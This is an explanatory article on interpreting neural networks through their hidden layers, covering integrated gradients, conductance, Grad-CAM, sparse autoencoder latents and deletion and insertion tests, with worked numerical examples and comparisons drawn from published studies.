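# Explaining neural networks through their intermediate layers, and testing what the learned filters detect

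## Layers, units and the two questions an explanation must answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Between the input and the output are layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Engineers choose how many numbers a layer holds, but training determines what those numbers represent.

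Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks reach their predictions. A common way to explain a single prediction is to mark the pixels, or the words in a language model's input, that raised its score. Researchers can also identify which numbers in an intermediate layer raised the score. That explanation is often shorter, but "number 52 in the third layer raised the score" means little until someone finds out what number 52 responds to.

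Cutting the chain at any layer splits the network F into two functions. The first, h, runs from the input x to the chosen layer, and g runs from there to the output:

F(x) = g(h(x))

The cut is clean only if everything the later layers use passes through it. The layer at the cut is called an intermediate layer, or hidden layer, and h(x) is the list of numbers it holds for the input x. A unit is any part of the network that gives one such number, and that number is its activation on x. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count both single neurons and weighted sums of neurons as units.

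### Filters and scores

In image networks the usual unit is a filter, also called a channel: a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* works through a very small one. The image has six rows of eight pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, and every row is

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

so a black band runs down the middle. The filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. At each position the network multiplies the left pixel by 1 and the right pixel by −1, then adds the results. Two equal neighbours give 0. White followed by black gives 1, and black followed by white gives −1. Every row of the output is therefore

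0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0

This grid of outputs is the filter's activation map. If the image is turned on its side, so that its edges run horizontally, the map is zero everywhere. In these images, the filter responds only to vertical edges. The filter can also be learned instead of designed by hand. In the textbook's example, the weights started at random values and reached about 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of training on the image and the desired map.

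Most networks then pass the map through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here it sets the −1 to zero, which leaves a detector for white-to-black edges only. A filter in a later layer works the same way, but its input is all the activation maps of the previous layer instead of raw pixels.

Each activation depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. The edge filter's is two pixels wide. Stacking layers widens it: after two layers of 2×2 filters, one activation depends on a 3×3 patch. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width r as

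r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × s_1 × … × s_(l−1)

where the sum runs over the layers l, k_l is the width of the filters in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers of width-3 filters with stride 1 cover 7 pixels. Give the first two layers a stride of 2 and the width becomes 15. The receptive field limits what a unit can possibly detect: no unit with a 15-pixel field responds to the whole of a dog that fills the photograph.

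The last layer gives a raw score S_c for each class c. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explanations often start from the raw score because it isolates the evidence for the class itself. The probability of "zebra", by contrast, can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out.

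### Dividing a score among the inputs

An attribution divides the network's score among its inputs and gives each a signed share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the shares relative to a reference input x′ that represents the absence of signal. For images, this is usually a black picture. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

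The simplest candidate for a pixel's share of the score is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. One backward pass computes all the gradients.

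A gradient describes small changes, though, and a score can depend heavily on an input while being flat in its neighbourhood. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient attribution gives x no credit, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

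Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the reference to the input. The share of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average gradient as α moves from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the actual input), and the factor in front is the change in x_i from its reference value. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in the input gives a share of 1, which is the full change in the output.

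That agreement holds in general and is called completeness. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score at the input minus the score at the reference. Practitioners approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically 20 to 300. They use completeness to check the approximation, and use more points if the shares don't add up to this difference.

Completeness fixes only the total of the shares, so it does not prove that each share is right. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from their reference values one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input one half. Both sets of shares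 are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". The shares also depend on the reference. With a black reference, even the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat get a share of exactly zero, because their values do not differ from the reference.

### Contribution and detection

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extends this arithmetic from pixels to the units of a hidden layer. It defines a unit's conductance as the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that passes through that unit. Conductance measures how much the unit contributed to the output. A separate question is what the unit detects, meaning which inputs activate it and which do not.

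The split F(x) = g(h(x)) shows why asking what a unit detects differs from asking what it contributes to the output. What unit k detects depends only on h, so changing the weights in g would not affect it. Its contribution also depends on g and on the activations of the other units in its layer.

Suppose a network adds up the edge filter's map after the ReLU, multiplies the total by 0.5 and adds the result to its score for "zebra". On the image with the black band, the map contains six 1s, so the filter adds 3 points relative to a black image. An analyst computes this contribution correctly, but looks at a few zebra photographs in which the filter is active and labels it "stripes". That label is wrong, because a dark doorway in a white wall activates the filter just as well. If the multiplier is −0.5 instead, the filter takes 3 points away. A second analyst correctly describes the filter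 as a detector of white-to-black vertical edges, but wrongly assumes that it must raise the zebra score because zebras have plenty of those edges.

The sign error in the second case is easy to make in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that an activation after a ReLU is never negative, so a large activation cannot show whether a unit raised or lowered the network's output. They also note that feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a unit, does not show how important the unit is.

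Researchers have argued over a version of this gap in image classifiers. Some units are highly class-selective, meaning they activate much more for one class than for the rest. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments that tested whether these units matter most by ablation, switching off one unit at a time and measuring the damage. Selective units were no more important to overall accuracy than units with no obvious preference. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, since removing a single selective unit could cause a huge drop in accuracy on one class.

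The two results are compatible because, with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely would lower a network's overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. How much a unit contributes therefore depends on which output is measured. A selective unit's importance in a finished network also doesn't show that the network needed such units. In a later experiment, which the 2020 review also describes, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks could do largely without it, and sometimes performed better.

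### Units that respond to several things

Many units, unlike those described so far, detect more than one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle property that the three share, since images generated to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny bonnets. Such a unit is called polysemantic. Its contribution to a given score is as easy to compute as any other unit's, but no single short label describes what it detects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example from language models, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

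The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular weighted combination of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. Olah and colleagues saw something like this between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. When each feature was present only rarely, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, although the features interfered with each other somewhat.

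If that is how a layer stores its features, single neurons are the wrong things to label, and the natural step is to look for the directions. Researchers often do so with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For a layer with activations h it computes

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

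The encoder (the first formula) turns h into a longer list a, whose entries are the latents. The function σ and the training objective keep most of them at zero on any given input. The decoder (the second formula) adds up one direction for each active latent to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. This always leaves an error e = h − ĥ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds e back to ĥ, so that the model's outputs are unchanged before any latents are switched off, and then holds e fixed while switching them off. As a result, whatever e contributes to the output is not attributed to any latent.

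The two questions can have different answers for latents, as for other units. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents in Google's Gemma 2 language models on both questions. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its decoder direction most strongly promotes as the model's next output. The input score measures how often the tokens that most strongly activate the latent are on that list. The output score measures how much the listed tokens' probability rises when the researchers amplify the latent on a neutral prompt.

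One latent, whose list contains only forms of "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Another latent, with a list of forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl with messy hair, but none of the tokens that activated it most was a word for hair, so it would be wrong to label it a detector of the word "hair" because of its effect. Its input score of 0 means only that it activates on something other than what it promotes. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were typical in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third.

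The SAE's structure may explain why. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as a pair of vectors, one in the encoder that determines when it activates and one in the decoder that determines what it adds to the layer. The two need not match. They used the decoder vectors to predict which output token a latent should affect most, then set the latent to zero and measured the change in that token's score. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents of matched size. This is good evidence of how the latents affect the output but, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, it does not test which inputs activate them.

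## Choosing the layer: why intermediate features can be easier to attribute to than pixels

Any method that divides a score among pixels can also divide it among the units of a hidden layer. An analyst splits the network into F(x) = g(h(x)), where h computes the hidden layer and g computes the score from it, then treats h(x) as the input and explains only g. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, call this "significantly easier" than explaining the whole network.

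*Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)*, a tutorial for the attribution library SHAP, gives the usual reason for using an intermediate layer, which is that a higher convolutional layer is closer to the output. The tutorial uses VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones, and attributes its scores for two photographs to the activations at the fourth convolution. It does not compare the result with a pixel map. At least 12 of the 16 layers lie between that point and the output, so this choice skips only a small part of the network. Whether skipping layers helps depends on how the skipped layers would have changed the attribution.

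### Fewer steps and a less arbitrary reference

Take an image of two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and the network

F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first hidden unit is the white-to-black edge filter described earlier, and the second responds to the opposite edge. For the image (3, 1), the units have activations 2 and 0, so F = 2.

Black, grey and white images are all reasonable references for integrated gradients, because none contains an edge. On the line from any of these to (3, 1), the first pixel is brighter than the second, so the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. From the black image, (0, 0), the pixels change by 3 and 1, which gives shares of 3 and −1.

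| Reference | Shares of the two pixels | Hidden activations at the reference | Shares of the two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |

An analyst who picks the black reference would report that the second pixel lowered the score, while one who picks the white reference would give it all the credit. The hidden units get attributions of (2, 0) in both cases, because h maps every uniform image to the same activations before g is applied.

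This stability fails when the reference itself activates the hidden units. The image (1, 3) in the last row contains the opposite edge, and the hidden shares become (2, −2) because one edge has appeared and the other has gone. In general, two references give the same hidden shares if they produce the same hidden activations. The SHAP tutorial draws its references from a set of ImageNet photographs, which activate hidden units in many different ways, so the result above does not apply there.

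The choice of reference matters in real networks too. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) computed integrated gradients for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-rated blocks of pixels one by one with random values, and tracked how fast the network's score fell. A smaller area under the score curve is better, and changing the reference from black to random noise reduced it from 23.63 to 21.51 for one classifier and from 22.87 to 21.05 for another. They add that neither reference resembles a network's training images, and that there may be no single reference that suits every image.

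Rao and colleagues tested how a layer's depth affects attribution in seven image classifiers. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and measured what fraction of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph. The maps from integrated gradients hardly reflected the grid at the pixels, improved steadily at deeper layers, and picked out the right photograph very well at the last convolutional layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by a fixed rule for each layer, was less affected by distance from the output. It did well at every depth, including the pixels, but its results varied a lot with the choice of rules.

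Rao and colleagues point out a weakness in their grid test. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed, so an attribution to the "wrong" photograph may be correct.

### When the rest of the network is linear

Attribution becomes exact if g is linear, so that g(h) = b + Σ w_k h_k. Moving unit k from its reference activation h′_k to its actual activation h_k changes the score by

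w_k × (h_k − h′_k)

whatever the other units are doing. If the reference activation is zero, the share is simply weight times activation. Integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method disagreed earlier about a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, but they cannot disagree here, because no unit's effect depends on another's. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the wider point that several gradient-based methods are closely related and, under certain conditions, equivalent.

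Many image classifiers end in a linear step of this kind. They average each channel's activation map over all positions and pass the averages to a linear layer:

S_c = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/n) Σ_p A_k(p)

Here A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and n is the number of positions. Summing the terms within each channel gives that channel's share, while summing them at each position gives a class activation map (CAM), which shows where in the image the evidence came from. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies the same formula to vision transformers that average over image patches.

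Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings by using gradients in place of the weights. As Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set it out, the method averages the gradient over each channel's map and then takes a weighted sum of the maps:

α_k = (1/n) Σ_p ∂S_c/∂A_k(p), L(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

If the network ends in averaging and a linear layer, then α_k is w_k/n, and L(p) is the exact share of position p, with negative shares set to zero.

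Suppose the last layer has two channels and four positions. Channel 1 has the map (4, 0, 0, 0) and weight 2, and channel 2 has the map (0, 0, 4, 0) and weight −1. With b = 0, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the positions have shares of 2, 0, −1 and 0. Grad-CAM displays 2, 0, 0 and 0, which omits the evidence against the class and adds up to 2 instead of the score of 1.

Grad-CAM is only an approximation in VGG16, even at the last convolutional layer, because three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them follow that layer. Where attribution is exact, it is exact only for the raw score, because the softmax applied to it is not linear.

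### Fewer channels, though not always fewer numbers

A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values. The layer in the SHAP tutorial has only 128 channels, but each channel is a map of 112×112 positions, so the layer has about 1.6 million activations, about ten times as many numbers as the photograph. Attributions to this layer become much easier to read than attributions to pixels only after the analyst adds them up over all positions in each channel, which leaves 128 numbers.

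Adding up a channel's values across positions makes sense because the channel applies the same weights at every position. If a dog moves a little to the left, the pixels along its outline change, while the total activation of a channel that responds to fur may hardly change. Bacha and George (2025) observe in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that single pixels carry little information on their own and matter mainly in combination.

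Summing over positions can also hide a channel's effects. A channel that adds 5 points in one corner and removes 5 in another gets a share of zero. Grad-CAM has a related problem because it averages gradients over positions. Rao and colleagues showed this with a grid of photographs in which the same class appeared twice. They cut connections so that only one of those two photographs could affect the score, but Grad-CAM at the last layer highlighted both.

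### Why pixel maps are noisy

Pixel-level gradient maps usually look speckled, with high values scattered over both the background and the object. Researchers have proposed several causes, which have different implications for the choice of layer.

Perhaps the speckle is accurate and the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the top left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, and covering the corner hardly affected accuracy, yet the gradient maps were not zero there. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, that non-zero gradients don't always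 mark useful evidence. A non-zero gradient means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score, which may well be true of the patch.

Saturation, the flattening that gave 1 − ReLU(1 − x) a zero gradient at x = 2, is another possible explanation for the noise. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input case where the gradient vanishes once the inputs add up to more than 1. Saturation explains why important pixels can be missing from a map, but it explains less well why unimportant ones are highlighted. Integrated gradients was designed to deal with saturation, but Goh and colleagues still found its maps strikingly noisy.

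Their preferred explanation is shattered gradients. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever one piece meets the next. As networks get deeper, the gradient varies more sharply between inputs, until it resembles white noise. Two photographs that look identical can then have quite different attribution maps. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. If shattering is the cause, attributing to a hidden layer should help, since fewer ReLUs come after it.

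Kim and colleagues argue that background pixels receive gradients because the network fails to filter out irrelevant features. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if active units connect it to the output through every layer. When they switched off activations at intermediate layers for 100 images, removing activations on the object hurt the prediction of the correct class more than removing activations on the background. Yet background activations seemed to survive from layer to layer about as often as object activations, although the researchers judged this by eye and did not measure it. In the classifier Inception v4, the background gradients were fairly small at late layers and grew through repeated multiplication on the way back to the pixels.

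That growth is the most direct argument for stopping at a hidden layer, because it happens in the layers the analyst skips. Shattering could also explain the growth, and none of these experiments separates the two causes.

Some of the advantage may come from the coarser resolution of hidden layers. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps from integrated gradients and repeated their grid test. On the classifier VGG19, with a blur 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image, the blurred maps beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the whole network, so the pixel maps already contained the coarse information. Blurring did not help input times gradient, a simpler method, on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres activations. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) also argues that methods such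 as Grad-CAM gain smoothness by sacrificing faithfulness to the network.

### Testing the maps by removing pixels

An attribution map can look clean and still be wrong, so researchers check maps by editing the image. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in order, starting with the highest attribution, and record the class probability after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly and gives a large area.

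These scores mean little without a control. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM scored 0.888 on insertion over 200 images, while a random order scored 0.605. On deletion, Grad-CAM scored 0.081 and the random order scored 0.211. Results can also depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its curves over black, mean and blurred replacements.

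In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues used both tests to compare layers. Three of their networks, a ResNet34, a ResNet50 and an adversarially robust ResNet50, classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth, a ResNet18, detects tumours in microscope images from the Camelyon16 dataset. They applied the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift at the pixels and at a range of hidden layers, but computed Grad-CAM only at the last convolutional layer. DeepLift, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), assigns contributions according to how far each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a reference input.

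Hidden layers also have a noise problem. ResNets shrink their activation maps with stride-2 convolutions, in which the filter moves two positions at a time. Herdt and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 16×16 image of ones and a 2×2 filter with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At stride 2, the filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output therefore repeats the filter across the image, with −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the others, even though all the pixels are identical. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

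This checkerboard is a correct gradient, but it makes the maps hard to read. One remedy is to average the gradient over four copies shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction, which gives 0.5 everywhere in the example. Another is to build a surrogate network by replacing every stride-2 convolution except the first with a trained substitute that shrinks the map smoothly. The ResNet34 surrogate reached 73.12% accuracy, compared with 73.29% for the original. It is still a different network, and Herdt and colleagues leave open whether its explanations also hold for the original.

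Across four networks and two tests, a hidden layer gave the best score in six of the eight comparisons. Two of those six, the insertion scores for ResNet34 and the ordinary ResNet50, came from surrogates. DeepLift scored 0.679 and 0.706 on the surrogates, against 0.648 and 0.684 for Grad-CAM on the original networks. Those leads are small, and they compare explanations of different networks. The deletion results are more convincing because they come from the original networks, where DeepLift scored 0.045 and 0.044, against 0.127 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM.

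The best scores for integrated gradients show how much the answer varies:

| Network | Test | Best integrated gradients score | Where it came from | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.663 | Hidden layer, surrogate | 0.648 |
| ResNet34 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.052 | Hidden layer, original | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.683 | Hidden layer, surrogate | 0.684 |
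| ResNet50 | Deletion | 0.052 | Hidden layer, original | 0.147 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.544 | Input, original | 0.397 |
| Robust ResNet50 | Deletion | 0.042 | Input, original | 0.066 |
| ResNet18, tumours | Insertion | 0.775 | Hidden layer, original | 0.625 |
| ResNet18, tumours | Deletion | 0.030 | Input, original | 0.366 |

The input layer won two of the eight overall comparisons, including insertion on the robust ResNet50, where its 0.544 in the table was the best score of any method. This network was trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Kim and colleagues mention earlier findings that such networks have much cleaner gradient maps, and Herdt and colleagues found that this network's pixel-level maps were smooth. If noise is the main reason hidden layers do better elsewhere, we would expect their advantage to shrink on this network.

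No single layer was best in every case. For DeepLift on ResNet34 and the ordinary ResNet50, deletion scores were best at the end of the first of the network's four stages, while insertion scores were best at the second stage in one network and the third in the other. Picking the best of many hidden layers after seeing the scores also gives them an advantage over the input and Grad-CAM, which were each scored at only one layer. Even with a choice of hidden layers, the plain gradient's best insertion scores on these two networks, 0.559 and 0.531, were well below Grad-CAM's.

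The original networks in *Smooth Deep Saliency* have checkerboard maps and good deletion scores, while DeepLift's deletion scores on the smoother surrogates were 11.8% higher, meaning worse, on average over the ImageNet networks. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the originals rely on some pixels more than others, but damage from the pattern of deleted pixels could produce the same difference. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) found that plain gradients at the last layer of a ResNet-18 formed grid-like patterns that located the class no better than chance. Deleting the marked pixels still made the network's confidence drop steeply, apparently because a grid of holes disrupts any image.

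*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) looks for such artefacts inside the network by comparing the hidden activations of the edited image with those of the original. It also tests whether evidence for the class can arise from a black input.

### The last layer and vision transformers

The last layer is closest to the output, but it isn't always the best choice. Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods at the pixels and at the last spatial layer of five classifiers. They added random noise to each image 100 times and checked which pixels stayed consistently inside or outside the top-rated group. Every method was more stable at the last layer than at the pixels. But the plain gradient was among the most stable there because it produced uninformative grids, so a stable map isn't necessarily correct.

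Bacha and George found a drawback to using the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. Their task was slightly different, since they were mapping which parts of a training image had influenced a later prediction. The maps grew smoother with depth, as expected when software enlarges a 14×14 map to 224×224, but they stayed on the same object until the last convolutional layer, where the highlighted area spread and lost its focus.

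Choosing a layer is harder in vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. At every layer, attention mixes information between tokens. Many of these models add an extra token, called CLS, and the final classifier uses only that one. At the very end of such a network, the patch tokens have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map based on them is nearly blank. The map is correct, but this layer is not a useful place to compute it. In transformers that average their patch tokens instead, the last layer works well, and a class activation map is exact.

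Wall and colleagues applied many versions of Grad-CAM to one photograph of a terrier, using ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer. The team counted well over 100 reasonable maps for this one model, depending on the layer, the point within the layer and the way of weighting gradients. Some maps highlighted the dog, and others looked almost like the inverse of those maps. Of 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. An author who tries several layers and prints the most convincing map is choosing an explanation by its appearance.

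Some cuts also leave out part of the computation. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running total that bypasses the layer, so attributing to the result alone misses what the total already contained. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. It estimated that many layers contribute to the final CLS token, with several early ones contributing at least as much as the last. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), by contrast, uses only later layers, on the grounds that information distinguishing the classes is concentrated there. Both can be true, because an early layer may supply information that helps tell classes apart only after later layers have processed it.

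### What a hidden-layer explanation leaves out

The right amount of detail depends on what the analyst wants to know. Herdt and colleagues also studied a network that outlines tumours in microscope images. Its pixel maps showed edges and noise. The map at the last convolutional layer of its encoder highlighted the whole tumour, which the network's own output already showed. The map at the first stage was more useful because, with the surrogate, it picked out individual cell nuclei. At the next two stages, the map showed structures formed by groups of nuclei.

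Laying such a map over the image assumes that each activation describes the spot beneath it, which Herdt and colleagues list among their limitations. This assumption can fail because a unit late in a network can have a receptive field that covers most of the image, and attention in a transformer can bring in information from any patch.

A more basic drawback is that the explanation covers only g. In the two-pixel example, the hidden shares were stable because they did not address whether the bright pixel or the dark one deserves the credit, which is the question that made the pixel shares unstable. Answering that question requires explaining h. In the extreme case, an analyst could cut the network at the output and explain the zebra score by the zebra score, which would be perfectly accurate but uninformative.

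The units also still need an interpretation. The formula for the two-pixel network shows what each unit detects, but the 128 channels in the SHAP tutorial come with no such formula.

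## Computing each unit's contribution and checking it by removal

An analyst first splits the network into F(x) = g(h(x)), where each unit k in the hidden layer has an activation h_k(x), and then calculates how much each unit contributed to the score. Researchers have used four measures, which can give different sizes and signs for the same unit's contribution.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the activation itself:

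h_k(x)

A unit's activation takes no account of g, the later layers, so it can't reflect how they use the unit. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested this on VGG16 in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They kept some of the 4,096 units in its first fully connected layer, set the rest to zero and measured how many images of one class the reduced network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images. The best reduced network recognised 71% when they chose units by their influence on the class score, but only 21% when they chose units by average activation. Choosing by influence also worked better for the other four classes they tried.

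Gradient times activation brings in g by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the score:

h_k(x) × ∂g/∂h_k

This has a sign, and it equals the exact share if g is linear and the unit's reference activation is zero.

Internal influence, the measure that Leino and colleagues propose, leaves out the activation and averages the gradient over a distribution P of inputs:

χ_k = ∫ (∂g/∂h_k) P(x) dx

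The distribution can be a single image, all the images of one class, or the line of images between a reference x′ and the actual input x. Leino and colleagues show that only the formula above satisfies two axioms together with their conditions for measuring the influence of inputs. The first axiom, slice invariance, requires that a unit's influence not depend on where the analyst cuts the network, as long as the unit computes the same function of the input and the output depends on it in the same way. The second, preprocessing, requires that a hidden unit that perfectly predicts one input from the others have the same influence as that input.

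Conductance, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, follows each pixel's effect through the unit. Write x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) for the image at point α on the line. The conductance of unit k is

Cond_k = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_k) × (∂h_k/∂x_i) dα

with both derivatives taken at x(α). The second derivative is the effect of pixel i on the unit, and the first is the effect of the unit on the score. The conductance of a whole filter is the sum over all its positions.

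### Why conductances add up, and a cheaper way to compute them

For any pixel i, the chain rule gives

Σ_k (∂g/∂h_k) × (∂h_k/∂x_i) = ∂F/∂x_i

where the sum runs over every unit in the layer. Adding up all the conductances therefore turns the product inside the integral into the ordinary gradient of the network:

Σ_k Cond_k = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα = F(x) − F(x′)

The middle expression is the sum of the integrated gradients over all pixels, which completeness makes equal to the change in output.

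The original formula is expensive because it needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that summing over the pixels first removes the problem. As α increases, pixel i changes at the rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule

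Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂h_k/∂x_i = dh_k/dα

which is simply the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line. Conductance becomes

Cond_k = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂h_k) × (dh_k/dα) dα

In practice, the analyst takes n steps along the line. At each step s, the program multiplies the gradient by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, and it adds up the results:

Cond_k ≈ Σ_s (∂g/∂h_k at x_s) × (h_k(x_s) − h_k(x_(s−1)))

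Conductance applies integrated gradients to the hidden layer. It moves the image in a straight line from x′ to x, and the activations follow whatever curve results. If h(x) were treated as an ordinary input, the activations would instead move in a straight line from h(x′) to h(x).

A unit's share can depend on whether the path is straight in the hidden layer or in the input. Suppose a single input x goes from 0 to 1, the hidden units are h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the score is h₁ × h₂. A straight line through the hidden layer gives each unit one half. Conductance gives ∫α² dα = 1/3 to the first unit and ∫(α × 2α) dα = 2/3 to the second, because most of the second unit's rise comes when the first is already active. Both methods give shares that add up to the full change in the score. Two references with identical hidden activations can also produce different conductances, because the images between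 the reference and the input differ.

### Three networks with one hidden unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for conductance with three tiny networks, each with a single hidden unit y and a reference input of 0. Since y is the only unit in its layer, its contribution should equal the whole change in output. The paper misprints the first two networks. The first has max where it needs min, and the second uses an input just below 1, where gradient times activation is zero instead of too large. With those slips corrected, and taking e = 0.1 for the input 1 + e in the second case, the results are:

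| Network and input | Change in output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, output min(y, 1), x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = x, output max(y − 1, 0), x = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| y = −x, output y, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

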